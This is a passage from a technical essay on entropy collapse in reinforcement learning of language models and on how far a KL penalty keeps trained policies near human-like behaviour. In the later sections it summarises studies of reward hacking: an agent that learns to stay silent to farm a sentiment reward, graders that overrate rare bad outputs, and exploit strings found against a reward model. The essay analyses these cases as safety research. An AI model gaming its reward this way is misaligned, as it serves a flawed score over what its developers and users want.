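This reason for softness can survive greater capability, because a system can get better at finding high-scoring replies without learning whether the score is what the developer wanted. It weakens if the developer's rewards become more accurate. The theorems take β as given, and nothing in training matches it to the size of the likely errors, so they don't establish that developers should keep β large while their graders are unreliable. The reward changes they allow also never lower the reference policy's average reward, so the guarantee doesn't cover a grader that overrates all human-like behaviour.

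### When an opponent can predict the agent

The adversary may also be a real opponent. In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The matcher wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Suppose the matcher shows heads with probability q and the opponent has worked out q. The matcher averages 2q − 1 if the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2q if the opponent shows tails. The opponent picks whichever is worse for the matcher, who therefore averages −|2q − 1|. A matcher who always shows heads loses 1 every round, one who shows heads 60% of the time loses 0.2 on average, and one who shows heads half the time breaks even.

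If both players show each side half the time, neither can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Brekelmans and colleagues note that a player who randomizes in such an equilibrium is indifferent between the options. The matcher gains nothing from randomizing on any single toss, and does it only because the opponent could exploit a fixed habit.

The best mixture can differ from the one a softmax policy would produce. Suppose the matcher's prize for matching on heads rises to 2, and the opponent loses the same amount. If the matcher shows heads with probability q, it gains 3q − 1 on average when the opponent shows heads and 1 − 2q when the opponent shows tails. These are equal at q = 0.4, so the matcher should show heads less often than tails even though heads has the bigger prize, and it will gain 0.2 per round on average. In equilibrium, heads and tails have the same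 expected payoff for the matcher, so a softmax policy with no reference policy would show each half the time. The opponent could then hold the matcher's average gain to zero by always showing tails.

Greater capability doesn't remove this kind of randomness, and facing a better predictor makes it more necessary. But an agent that randomizes for this reason can still be a hard maximizer. In the original game, if the opponent shows heads 51% of the time and won't adapt, the best reply is to show heads every time, for an average gain of 0.02 per round. The agent randomizes only when its options are exactly tied, and otherwise always picks the better one. It also doesn't need true randomness, because a fixed sequence works just as well if the opponent can't guess it.

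By inference, mixed strategies should matter for AI products that face an opponent, such as a system that chooses which transactions to audit for fraud. This reason for randomness does not apply to a coding assistant whose user wants the program to work, because the user is not an opponent.

### When the same shock hits every copy

*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) shows how natural selection can favour randomness even without an opponent. In its model, each individual lives for one generation and makes one choice between two actions. It takes the first with probability f, which its offspring inherit exactly. The environment then determines which action was right, and this is the same for everyone.

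Suppose the right choice yields 3 offspring and the wrong one yields none, and the first action is right in 75% of generations. An individual that always takes it has 2.25 offspring on average, more than under any other policy. But all its relatives do the same, so they are wiped out the first time that action is wrong. The chance of this happening within 10 generations is 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%.

A large population of individuals that take the first action with probability f grows by a factor of 3f in a good generation and 3(1 − f) in a bad one. Its growth compounds, so the quantity that matters in the long run is the average logarithm:

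ln 3 + 0.75·ln f + 0.25·ln(1 − f)

Setting the derivative to zero gives 0.75/f = 0.25/(1 − f), so f = 0.75. The best policy is to match the odds, which psychologists call probability matching.

| How often individuals take the first action | Average offspring per individual | Long-run growth factor per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 75% | 1.88 | 1.71 |
| 90% | 2.10 | 1.56 |
| 99% | 2.24 | 0.94 |
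| 100% | 2.25 | 0 (extinction) |

The averages in the middle column are misleading for the maximizers. After 10 generations, a founder that always takes the first action has about 3,300 descendants on average, but it has a 94.4% chance of having none and a 5.6% chance of having 59,049. A founder of the matching type has about 210 descendants in a run with the usual share of bad generations. Compounding hurts individuals that stake everything on the more likely outcome, as it hurt the investor who ignored tiny advantages.

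One of the two assumptions behind the result is that every individual faces the same shock. If each had its own independent luck, some would always survive, the population would grow at the average rate, and the type that always takes the first action would win with a growth factor of 2.25. Brennan and Lo find more generally that independent risks favour the choice that is best for the individual.

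The other assumption is that a wrong choice is disastrous. If it still yields at least 1 offspring in this example, always taking the first action gives the fastest growth, by Brennan and Lo's general condition. Probability matching also differs from a softmax policy because it doesn't respond to the size of the payoff here. If the right choice yielded 30 offspring instead of 3, the best f would still be 0.75, but a softmax policy would become much more deterministic.

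A more capable agent could forecast the environment better, so it would have less to hedge against. If its forecast is right 99% of the time, the best policy follows the forecast 99% of the time. The randomness therefore decreases as forecasts improve, but it doesn't reach zero until they are perfect.

Applying this to AI products is an inference by analogy. Copies of one model share their mistakes, but a company that adds up results across its users has no reason to match the odds. Always taking the better option would be right 75% of the time on average, while matching would be right only 62.5%. Hedging becomes worthwhile if a mistake made by every copy at once could destroy the product or the company. The company could also hedge by running several different deterministic models.

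## How reinforcement learning concentrates a policy

Language models usually lose most of their randomness early in reinforcement learning, which researchers call entropy collapse. Researchers have studied it mainly in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the model's answer to a maths or coding problem and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The odds formula describes only the optimal policy, and during training the usual update rule favours whatever the model already does often.

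### One policy-gradient update

To pick a token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training changes the policy by changing the logits, which are not themselves rewards.

In a policy-gradient update, the model writes several replies to a prompt and a grader scores them. Each reply's advantage is its reward minus the average reward for that prompt. The training program then raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest. In an idealized model with a separate adjustable logit for each option, the average effect of one update on the logit z of option a is

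Δz(a) = η·π(a)·A(a)

where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the advantage. The factor π(a) appears because the update can reinforce an option only when the model samples it.

Suppose a model picks one option 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and only the common option earns a reward of 1. The average reward is 0.9, so the advantages are 0.1 and −0.9. The logits change by 0.09η and −0.09η. With η = 1, the common option rises from 90% to 91.5% and the entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.291. If only the rare option earns the reward instead, the logits change by the same amounts in the opposite direction, and the entropy rises to 0.362.

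Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, give the general rule for a small step in this idealized model:

ΔH ≈ −η·Cov(log π(a), π(a)·A(a))

When the model's more likely options also earn above-average rewards, the covariance is usually positive, and entropy then falls. In a training run with the open model Qwen2.5-7B, Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed positive throughout and was larger on prompts that were easy for the model. A few tokens had an outsized effect. At the first step, the covariance averaged 0.003 across all tokens but 5.65 across the top 0.02%.

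The rule predicts real training well. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) compared successive saved copies of models from 11 training runs. The covariance correctly predicted whether entropy would rise or fall in 42 of 44 cases.

Rewarding a rare option raises entropy only at first. In the two-option example, once the rewarded option's probability passes 50%, each further reward lowers entropy. If one answer earns more reward than all the others, plain reward maximization leads to near-zero entropy, whether that answer starts out rare or common.

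### The entropy–performance law

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models from four families, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on maths and coding problems. By default they used no KL penalty. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 updates accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy, and the first 800 accounted for 94% and 93%.

They found that one curve fitted the relationship between the two:

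R = −a·exp(H) + b

Here R is accuracy on held-out problems, H is the average entropy per token, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and dataset. R rises as H falls, and reaches its ceiling of b − a when H is zero. For example, a model that starts at an entropy of 0.5 and falls to 0.1 has made 84% of the gain the formula allows.

When Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models, it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of 0.9 percentage points in maths and 1.2 in coding. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model. Cui and colleagues concluded that the model gained reward by losing entropy, and that further training would bring little improvement once the entropy had run out.

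The fit doesn't establish that lower entropy causes higher accuracy, so it doesn't show that competition for accuracy would drive models toward determinism. In an ordinary run, both entropy and accuracy change quickly and then level off, and two curves with that shape can fit each other well for many reasons. Cui and colleagues also caution that the law may not be universal, because other models and training data have produced different patterns.

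Their attempts to keep entropy up gave mixed results. A KL penalty kept entropy stable but lowered accuracy. An entropy bonus had little effect at a weight of 0.001 and made entropy explode at 0.01. At 0.005 it kept entropy steady but didn't improve on the other runs.

Restraining only the few tokens with the highest covariance worked better. One such method, KL-Cov, raised average accuracy on seven maths benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 45.8% to 52.2% for Qwen2.5-32B. It also kept entropy more than ten times higher than the plateau reached in ordinary training. Under the fitted law, higher entropy should have meant lower accuracy, so the law describes training without such intervention and does not set a limit on what training can achieve.

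### How GRPO magnifies small gains

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training algorithm, changes how the size of a reward affects an update. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and computes each reply's advantage as

A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The division cancels the scale of the rewards. The table works this out for groups of eight replies.

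| Rewards in the group | Advantages with the division | Advantages without it |
|---|---|---|
| Four at 1, four at 0 | 1 and −1 | 0.5 and −0.5 |
| Four at 1.00, four at 0.99 | 1 and −1 | 0.005 and −0.005 |
| One at 1.01, seven at 1.00 | 2.65 and −0.38 | 0.009 and −0.001 |
| Two each at 1.01, 1.00, 0.01 and 0 | 1.01, 0.99, −0.99 and −1.01 | 0.505, 0.495, −0.495 and −0.505 |

A gain of 0.01 in the second row pushes the policy exactly as hard as a gain of 1 in the first. If only one reply earns the extra 0.01, it gets an even larger push.

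This matters only if the gain is consistent. If the extra 0.01 of reward goes to replies at random, the updates from different groups will mostly cancel out. Larger reward differences within the group also shrink its effect. In the last row, where half the replies are wrong, an extra 0.01 adds only 0.02 to the advantage, compared with 2 in the second row.

Small gains in reward have their full effect on prompts where the replies are otherwise equally good. As a model improves, there are more prompts where every reply is correct, and a pass/fail grader provides no signal on those. But if the grader also gives a small bonus for something like brevity, GRPO will train on the bonus as strongly as it once trained on getting the answer right.

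The division can also weaken a KL penalty. Dividing rewards by 0.005, as in the second row, multiplies them by 200. If the developer adds the penalty separately, as Cui and colleagues did, a β of 0.1 then acts like a β of 0.0005. In the earlier example of an unusual way to finish a task, that change raises the probability of the unusual way from 0.1% to over 99.99%. Training could take a long time to reach that level, because an option with a probability of 1 in 1,000 appears in fewer than 1% of groups of eight.

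A variant called Dr. GRPO drops the division and only subtracts the group's mean, so a gain of 0.01 pushes a hundredth as hard as a gain of 1. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses this variant.

Dropping the division doesn't seem to prevent entropy collapse, though. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with LOOP, a similar algorithm without the division. GRPO lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training, and LOOP behaved much the same. This is unsurprising, because with pass/fail rewards and groups of eight, the division only makes the advantages two to three times larger. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about gaps of 0.01, and the case that GRPO magnifies them rests on the arithmetic above.

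### Collapse between equally good answers

A policy can also concentrate on one of several answers that earn the same reward. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this follows from maximizing average reward, even with perfect exploration. Subtracting the logit changes of two outcomes, i and j, gives the rate at which their odds change under the plain policy gradient:

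d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i·A_i − p_j·A_j

If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gets the larger update. This makes it more common still, which increases its next update.

Sinha and colleagues say collapse is inevitable, even among outcomes with equal rewards. This claim is too strong, because if every outcome earns the same reward, all advantages are zero and, by their own equation, the odds don't change. The feedback occurs only if some outcome earns less, which keeps the advantages of the better outcomes above zero.

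Suppose a model gives correct answer A 30% of the time, equally correct answer B 20% of the time, and a wrong answer 50% of the time. Solving the equation for this case gives A 82% and B 17% when errors have fallen to 1%, and A 93% and B 7% when errors have fallen to 0.1%. B's share keeps shrinking, but more and more slowly, because the advantage of a correct answer equals the remaining share of errors.

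The title of their paper also overstates the objective's role. The objective is average reward, which is the same for any mixture of A and B. The drift comes from following the objective's plain gradient. Cui and colleagues show that under a different update rule, the natural policy gradient, an option's logit changes in proportion to its advantage alone. A and B would then keep their original odds.

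Still, the mechanism may explain why GX-Chen and colleagues' model collapsed onto one of two equally rewarded numbers, which the odds formula could not explain. If other outputs earned less, the feedback would have favoured whichever number was more common at the start.

As a remedy, Sinha and colleagues propose dividing each reward by how often its outcome appears in the group. They tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with many valid answers, and measured what fraction of the valid answers each trained model found. The fraction rose from 16% to 44% in a causal inference task, from 32% to 90% in a 3D shape reconstruction task, and from 10% to 61% in a genetic interaction task.

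In theory, this method settles on probabilities proportional to reward. The resulting policy is very soft and would choose an option worth 1.01 over one worth 1.00 just 50.2% of the time. But without a KL penalty, the method also discards the reference policy's odds. In the example of the unusual way to finish a task, the unusual option would go from one choice in 1,000 to about half. A method that preserves variety among good answers can therefore make strange behaviour much more common if the grader scores it well.

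### Clipping and rounding

Part of the collapse comes from a rule called clipping, regardless of which replies earn a reward. Training programs often make several updates from the same batch of replies, and clipping limits how far those updates move the policy. With the usual limits, once a token's probability has risen or fallen by 20% since the model wrote the batch, the program ignores changes that would move it further in that direction.

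The upper limit mainly restricts rare tokens. A token with a probability of 1% reaches the limit at 1.2%, but one at 90% would reach it only at 108%, so the limit never stops its probability from rising when it is rewarded.

Park and colleagues isolated the effect of clipping by assigning rewards at random. Random rewards give a model nothing to learn, and in their idealized analysis, training on them without clipping leaves entropy unchanged on average. With the usual clipping limits, entropy fell in models from three families (Qwen, Llama and Olmo), because the upper limit lowered entropy more than the lower limit raised it.

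They then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on maths with real rewards and no upper limit. On four benchmarks, the average accuracy of single attempts barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Pass@32, the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, rose from 53.5% to 58.5%. The runs varied by about three points, so the gain in pass@32 is suggestive but not large.

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with another model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. Raising the upper limit to 28% prevented entropy collapse. Letting token probabilities fall by up to 28% instead of 20% made the collapse worse.

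Rounding errors can also reduce a policy's entropy. Petrenko and colleagues show that a common 16-bit number format makes probability increases look slightly larger than they are, so rewarded tokens reach the upper limit on those increases too soon. When they fixed the rounding and switched to a more precise 16-bit format, a training run that had collapsed gained entropy instead. They suggest that some reported cases of entropy collapse may have been artifacts of numerical precision.

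These findings weaken the argument that collapse happens because competition for accuracy requires it. A developer can cause or prevent collapse with a setting that few users would hear about.

### Accuracy without the loss of entropy

Jin and colleagues tested whether accuracy can improve without a lasting drop in entropy. They measured the entropy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,000 prompts before training, then added an entropy bonus that switched on whenever entropy fell below that level and grew stronger if entropy stayed below it. Entropy dropped sharply at first, recovered, and then fluctuated around its starting level. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition maths problems, kept rising and ended higher than in a run without the bonus.

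This result comes from a single model trained on maths, but it is enough to show that a model doesn't have to lose entropy to improve.

Jin and colleagues also measured the correlation between entropy and accuracy during training. On LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, it was −0.89, so accuracy was higher when entropy was lower. On IF-Eval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, it was 0.63, so accuracy was lower when entropy was lower. Among the maths benchmarks, it was 0.42 on AIME 2024 and close to zero on the other four. The training data contained only maths, so the coding result suggests that a fall in entropy can accompany better performance on other tasks, though the IF-Eval result suggests that this isn't true of all of them.

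Lower entropy also went with overconfidence. After GRPO training, the model gave higher probability to its replies whether they were right or wrong, and the gap in probability between right and wrong replies shrank. It had become more deterministic without getting better at recognizing which answer was correct. The overconfidence was worst when Jin and colleagues deliberately pushed entropy down and mildest when they used the largest entropy bonus.

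Petrenko and colleagues studied when during training entropy matters for accuracy. They trained Qwen-3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on AppWorld, a set of tasks in which an agent uses software tools, and also trained the smaller model on competition maths. Runs with low entropy throughout ended with lower accuracy, but accuracy hardly differed between runs whose entropy diverged only in the last steps. Entropy and accuracy were more strongly related on AppWorld than on maths, perhaps because the Qwen-3 models had already been trained on a lot of maths and needed less exploration.

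Entropy collapse also made later training less effective. When Petrenko and colleagues trained a model with GRPO on one of the two task sets and then trained it on the other, it learned the second set poorly. Models that had kept their entropy learned much better. A company that plans several rounds of training therefore has a practical reason to avoid early collapse.

Yu and colleagues trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six algorithms and found that the algorithms that kept more entropy were not always more accurate. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, Clip-Cov, another method from Cui and colleagues, ended with some of the lowest entropy but had the best average accuracy, 27.8%. KL-Cov kept more entropy late in training and scored 23.4%. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, KL-Cov scored highest.

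These rankings are uncertain because Yu and colleagues ran each algorithm only once per model size and some of the benchmarks are tiny. One more correct answer on AIME 2024, for example, adds 3.3 percentage points. The result for an algorithm called GTPO is more striking and doesn't depend on the exact ranking. GTPO drove entropy close to zero within the first quarter of training, and the 7-billion-parameter model still answered 71.0% of problems correctly on MATH500, a larger maths benchmark. The model scored 71.8% with GRPO and 36.0% before training.

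Average entropy is a poor guide partly because it mixes several kinds of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that models were generally less certain of their tokens in failed replies than in successful ones, even on the same questions. A model's average entropy can therefore drop just because it fails less often. It can also drop because the model standardizes its wording or stops using one of two valid proof methods, and the average alone doesn't show which of these changes occurred.

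To measure the last kind of loss, Yu and colleagues grouped correct solutions by strategy and estimated how many strategies each model effectively used. After training, models kept between 84% and nearly 100% of their original variety. Those trained with GTPO kept the least at both model sizes. They also had the lowest pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds. For the larger model, pass@64 was 89.6% after GTPO, compared with 93.0% after GRPO and 94.8% before training.

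### What selection favours during training and at the end

Together, these experiments suggest that selection for performance favours keeping some entropy while a model still has something to discover. Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) apply this idea in *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective*, adjusting the clipping limits so that entropy rises in the first half of training and falls in the second. They report better results than standard methods on several benchmarks.

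Higher entropy at the end of training may help a model succeed over many attempts, but it seems to make little difference to accuracy on single attempts. When Park and colleagues trained a smaller model with 15 combinations of clipping limits, entropy correlated strongly with pass@32 but showed no clear relationship with average accuracy.

None of these experiments measured how strongly a trained model responds to a small difference in reward. They mostly used tasks where a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. A softmax policy can be almost perfect on such tasks and still choose two options almost equally often when their rewards differ by 0.01.

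The effect of a small gain on the policy depends on whether the grader rewards it, how long training lasts and how the algorithm scales rewards. Suppose two options start at 50% each in the idealized model, with a learning rate of 1 and no KL penalty. If one option's reward is 1 higher than the other's, the plain policy gradient needs about 54 updates to raise its probability to 99%. If the reward is only 0.01 higher, it needs about 5,400. GRPO divides each advantage by the spread of rewards in its group, so it needs about 10 updates in both cases, provided the groups are large enough to measure that spread accurately. If the rewards are exactly equal, the advantages are zero and the reward doesn't move either option from 50%, however long training lasts.

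## How far a KL penalty keeps a policy near human-like behaviour

Where developers still use one, a KL penalty should keep the trained model close to what a person would do, because the reference policy imitates human text. How close it stays depends first on the penalty's weight, β.

### How much extra reward a rare option needs

If an option is n times less likely than the usual one under the reference policy, the odds formula implies that it becomes the more likely of the two only when its reward is higher by more than β·ln(n).

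| Prior odds against the option | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.0069 |
| 1 million to 1 | 1.4 | 0.14 | 0.014 |
| 1 trillion to 1 | 2.8 | 0.28 | 0.028 |

*Extra reward at which the rare option becomes as likely as the usual one.*

At β = 0.1, there is a strong case that the KL penalty keeps a policy near human-like behaviour. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the odds of one option against another can shift by a factor of at most about 22,000, so an option with odds of a million to one against it stays rare whatever reward it gets. At any β, an option that earns no more reward than the usual one becomes no more likely relative to it, because options with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference policy.

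At β = 0.001, the KL penalty holds the policy only very weakly to the reference. If the reference gives two answers equal probability, a reward difference of 0.1 makes the better one exp(100), or about 2.7×10⁴³, times likelier than the other (GX-Chen and colleagues give 2.6×10⁴³). To cancel this, the reference would have to make the better answer half as likely as the other at each of 144 successive tokens.

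The balance also shifts quickly as β falls in their simulation with two good answers, where the rarer answer has the higher reward and overtakes the common one at β ≈ 0.132. By the formula, the common answer is favoured by about 4 to 1 at β = 0.5 and by 1.3 to 1 at β = 0.15. The rarer answer is favoured by 1.8 to 1 at β = 0.1 and by about 10 billion to 1 at β = 0.01.

A developer can also weaken the penalty's effect without lowering β, by replacing the reference with the newly trained model and training again. After one round, the optimal policy is proportional to π_ref·exp(R/β). If that policy becomes the new reference, the next round multiplies it by exp(R/β) again. As *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) explains, k rounds therefore have the same optimum as a single round with a penalty of β/k. In the earlier example, an unusual way to finish a task earns 0.01 more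 reward but starts at odds of 1,000 to 1 against. At β = 0.01, its share would be 0.27% after one round and 96% after ten.

In that paper's experiments, models trained with resets scored about as high on the reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) as the formula suggests, but their true reward was significantly higher than that of models trained without resets. The formula can't explain this difference, which the paper attributes to the path that training takes. Whether a model exploits its reward model evidently depends on more than its distance from the original reference.

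### Rare outputs that the grader overrates

A weak KL penalty does the most harm when the grader misjudges outputs that the reference policy rarely produces. *GARDO* (2025), which applies the odds formula to diffusion models (a kind of image generator), notes that reward hacking arises where the grader ranks two outputs in the wrong order. Following the reward does no harm where the grader ranks them correctly.

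Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse a simple case. A model produces bad outputs with probability ε, and an automated judge wrongly scores them γ higher than good ones. In the notation used here, the bad outputs take over once β falls below

γ / ln((1 − ε)/ε)

Suppose the reference policy produces bad outputs 1 time in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) and bad outputs earn 0.1 more reward than good ones (γ = 0.1). The optimal policy then produces bad outputs half the time when the KL penalty coefficient β is about 0.0145, and 96% of the time when β is 0.01.

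Checking the judge against experts may not reveal the problem, because experts who label typical outputs rarely see a bad one. Suppose there are 100 equally likely bad outputs, and each label corrects the judge only on the output labelled. Dandapanthula and colleagues' theorem implies that at β = 0.01, even after experts label 71,000 of the reference model's outputs, the trained model would, with 95% probability, still produce bad outputs at least 72% of the time.

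Dandapanthula and colleagues propose collecting labels on outputs that an optimized model might produce. In their experiment on clinical notes, they took these outputs from a model already trained against the flawed judge, then corrected the judge before the final training. In the simple case, about 1,500 such labels would be enough. This method reduced reward hacking on the clinical notes and in a test of sycophancy, while labels on the base model's outputs did not. The theory assumes the judge is close to the truth overall, which they admit developers usually can't verify.

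### A fix for variety that removes the anchor

GX-Chen and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, that the reference holds back good answers merely because they are rare. Their fix, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward of every answer y that scores above some threshold. It picks z, the good answer that the reference finds most likely, and sets

new reward of y = R(z) + β·[log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y)]

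In the optimal policy, the correction cancels π_ref(y), so all good answers are equally likely. Answers below the threshold keep their original rewards. The change in reward can be small. In the example with two good answers, the correction lowers the rarer answer's reward from 1.0 to 0.94 at β = 0.1.

The fix worked in their experiments. In the earlier task of picking 1 or 2 at random, many runs with MARA gave both numbers almost equally often instead of collapsing onto one. They also trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on open-ended chat and scored it with a second reward model not used in training. MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, and GRPO scored 1.32, each with an uncertainty of about 0.1. In a drug design task, MARA found an average of 6,834 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 6,569 for the standard method.

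This is clearly useful for drug design, but it has a drawback for safety. If both ways of finishing the task in the earlier example score above the threshold, the probability of the unusual one rises from 0.1% to 50% at β = 0.1. The penalty still limits low-scoring behaviour, but it no longer favours the human-like option among those that score above the threshold. MARA's safety therefore depends on the grader scoring unsafe behaviour below the threshold.

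### Why a learned imitator may be a poor anchor

Even a tight KL limit keeps the trained model close only to the reference policy, which is itself a model of human behaviour. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can have a small KL divergence from an imitator but an infinite KL divergence from the people the imitator copies.

Suppose a person never performs some action, an imitator performs it 0.5% of the time, and a trained policy is identical to the imitator. The policy's divergence from the imitator is zero. The person's divergence from the imitator, which is what training on human data reduces, is only 0.005 nats. But the policy's divergence from the person is infinite, because the policy sometimes performs an action that the person never does.

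In a situation unlike any in its training data, a good imitator is uncertain about what people would do, so it assigns some probability to actions they would never take. Reinforcement learning can then amplify whichever of these actions earns the most reward.

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with an idealized imitator, known as Solomonoff induction, that considers every computable hypothesis about human behaviour and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. The argument runs as follows:

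1. Take any hypothesis about how people act. It has a twin that makes the same predictions until some new event happens, and from then on predicts a policy that earns almost the maximum reward.
2. The twin needs a program only Δ bits longer. The extra bits describe the event, the reward and a search for a high-reward policy, along with a number that sets how much reward the search must find.
3. The twin therefore starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. Until the event happens, no data can tell them apart.
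4. Once the event happens, the imitator gives the reward-seeking policy at least 2^(−Δ) of its probability. An agent can switch to that policy for the rest of its life at a total KL cost of at most Δ·ln 2 nats.

If Δ were 100 bits, the switch would add at most 69 nats to the agent's total KL divergence, however long the agent went on acting. Spread over a million actions, that is 0.00007 nats per action. To rule out the switch, a developer would have to keep the agent's total KL divergence over its lifetime below what the switch adds.

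More human data would barely raise the safe limit. It would make some events familiar, but simple events that have never happened before keep occurring, as developers of self-driving cars have found with road conditions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also show that at least one other measure of distance, total variation, is worse. It adds up the differences between probabilities without taking ratios. If the developer limits total variation distance, the best policy raises the probability of only the reward-maximizing actions, even if the reference copies people perfectly. A finite KL divergence at least rules out any action to which the reference gives zero probability.

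### The silent teacher

To test whether anything like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, played the student and also served as the agent's reference policy. After each student reply, the agent received a reward between 0 and 1, based on a sentiment classifier's score for how positive the reply was. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

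Cohen and colleagues gave their agent a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. Ten nats is enough to raise an event's probability from 1 in 22,000 under the reference policy to certainty, and 20 nats is enough to do the same for a 1 in 485 million event. They used a budget because they had trouble with the usual fixed penalty. The agent ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with enough reward, and when they raised the penalty enough to stop this, the agent never learned anything.

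With a KL budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then also said nothing, and the classifier scored each empty reply as neutral, worth 0.5. Short turns let the agent collect many of these rewards. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to further silence, so staying silent used almost no more of the budget. With 10 nats, the agent could only partly establish this pattern.

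GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, compared the conversations in pairs and judged the untrained model's teaching better than the 10-nat agent's 85% of the time and better than the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the KL divergence per token was lower, but the 10-nat agent sent empty messages about as often and the 20-nat agent sent them more often. A small average divergence per token is therefore poor evidence that a model still behaves like its reference.

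The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that training can push an imitator into simple behaviour while keeping the KL divergence small. But the agent's silence is simple for reasons other than being optimal, so the claim that near-optimal policies tend to be simple remains untested. The experiment also didn't measure how far the agent was from real people. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing, and conclude that the agent was probably further from people than from Mixtral. The theorem concerns an imitator that no computer could run.

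As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps a set of plausible hypotheses about the people it copies and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If three hypotheses give an action 5%, 1% and 0%, the imitator gives it 0%. The probabilities then add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. As long as the true hypothesis is in the set, the imitator never overestimates how likely a person is to take an action, so any policy within a given KL limit of the imitator is also within that limit of the person. Nobody knows how to build a practical version, and Cohen and colleagues accept that staying this close to people could limit what a superhuman system achieves.

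### When the reward can be wildly wrong

A small KL divergence can fail to protect against reward errors even when the reference is perfect. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the reward as true utility plus an error. They show that the outcome depends on whether the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows.

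Suppose the reward under the reference policy exceeds t with probability 1/t³, for any t above 1. A new policy gives replies with rewards above t with probability 10/t and otherwise behaves as before. Its average reward is higher by about 15 whether t is a thousand or a million, because these replies become rarer only as fast as their rewards grow. But its KL divergence from the reference policy shrinks toward zero as t grows. If the reward instead has a light tail and exceeds t with probability exp(−t), the same change raises the average reward by about 10, and the KL divergence stays near 10 nats however large t is.

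| t | How often the new policy exceeds t | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In the last row, the heavy-tailed policy acts like the reference 99.999% of the time, so its true utility is hardly higher than the reference's, unless utility is heavy-tailed too. Nearly all of its extra reward comes from errors in the reward for a few extreme replies. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The total Z in the odds formula is infinite in this case, so no policy is optimal at any β, and a policy can always get more reward for almost no penalty.

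The result doesn't apply if the reward is bounded or light-tailed, so it doesn't cover training with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A weak penalty can still fail in that case, for the reasons above. Even with a heavy tail, the theorem shows only that bad policies with high reward exist. Kwa and colleagues think that ordinary training with a fixed β would more likely increase both the reward and the KL divergence, which might still improve true utility. They think the failure is more likely when developers cap the KL divergence or adjust β to hold the divergence at a target.

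Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, the optimal policy's utility grows without limit as β shrinks. Both conditions on the error matter. For example, if large errors occur only on mediocre replies, the highest scores go to mediocre replies that the grader misjudged, even if the errors average zero at every level of quality. Kwa and colleagues expect error to depend on utility in practice, and suggest that this may explain earlier experiments in which true quality fell as models moved away from their starting point.

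Their tests of two open reward models, with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters, mostly found light tails. Rewards for 16,000 replies from a chat model looked roughly normal, though the larger reward model's scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that would get extreme scores from the larger model. Using the best one 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. This exploit requires far too much divergence to cause catastrophic Goodhart, but a stronger search might find one that requires less.

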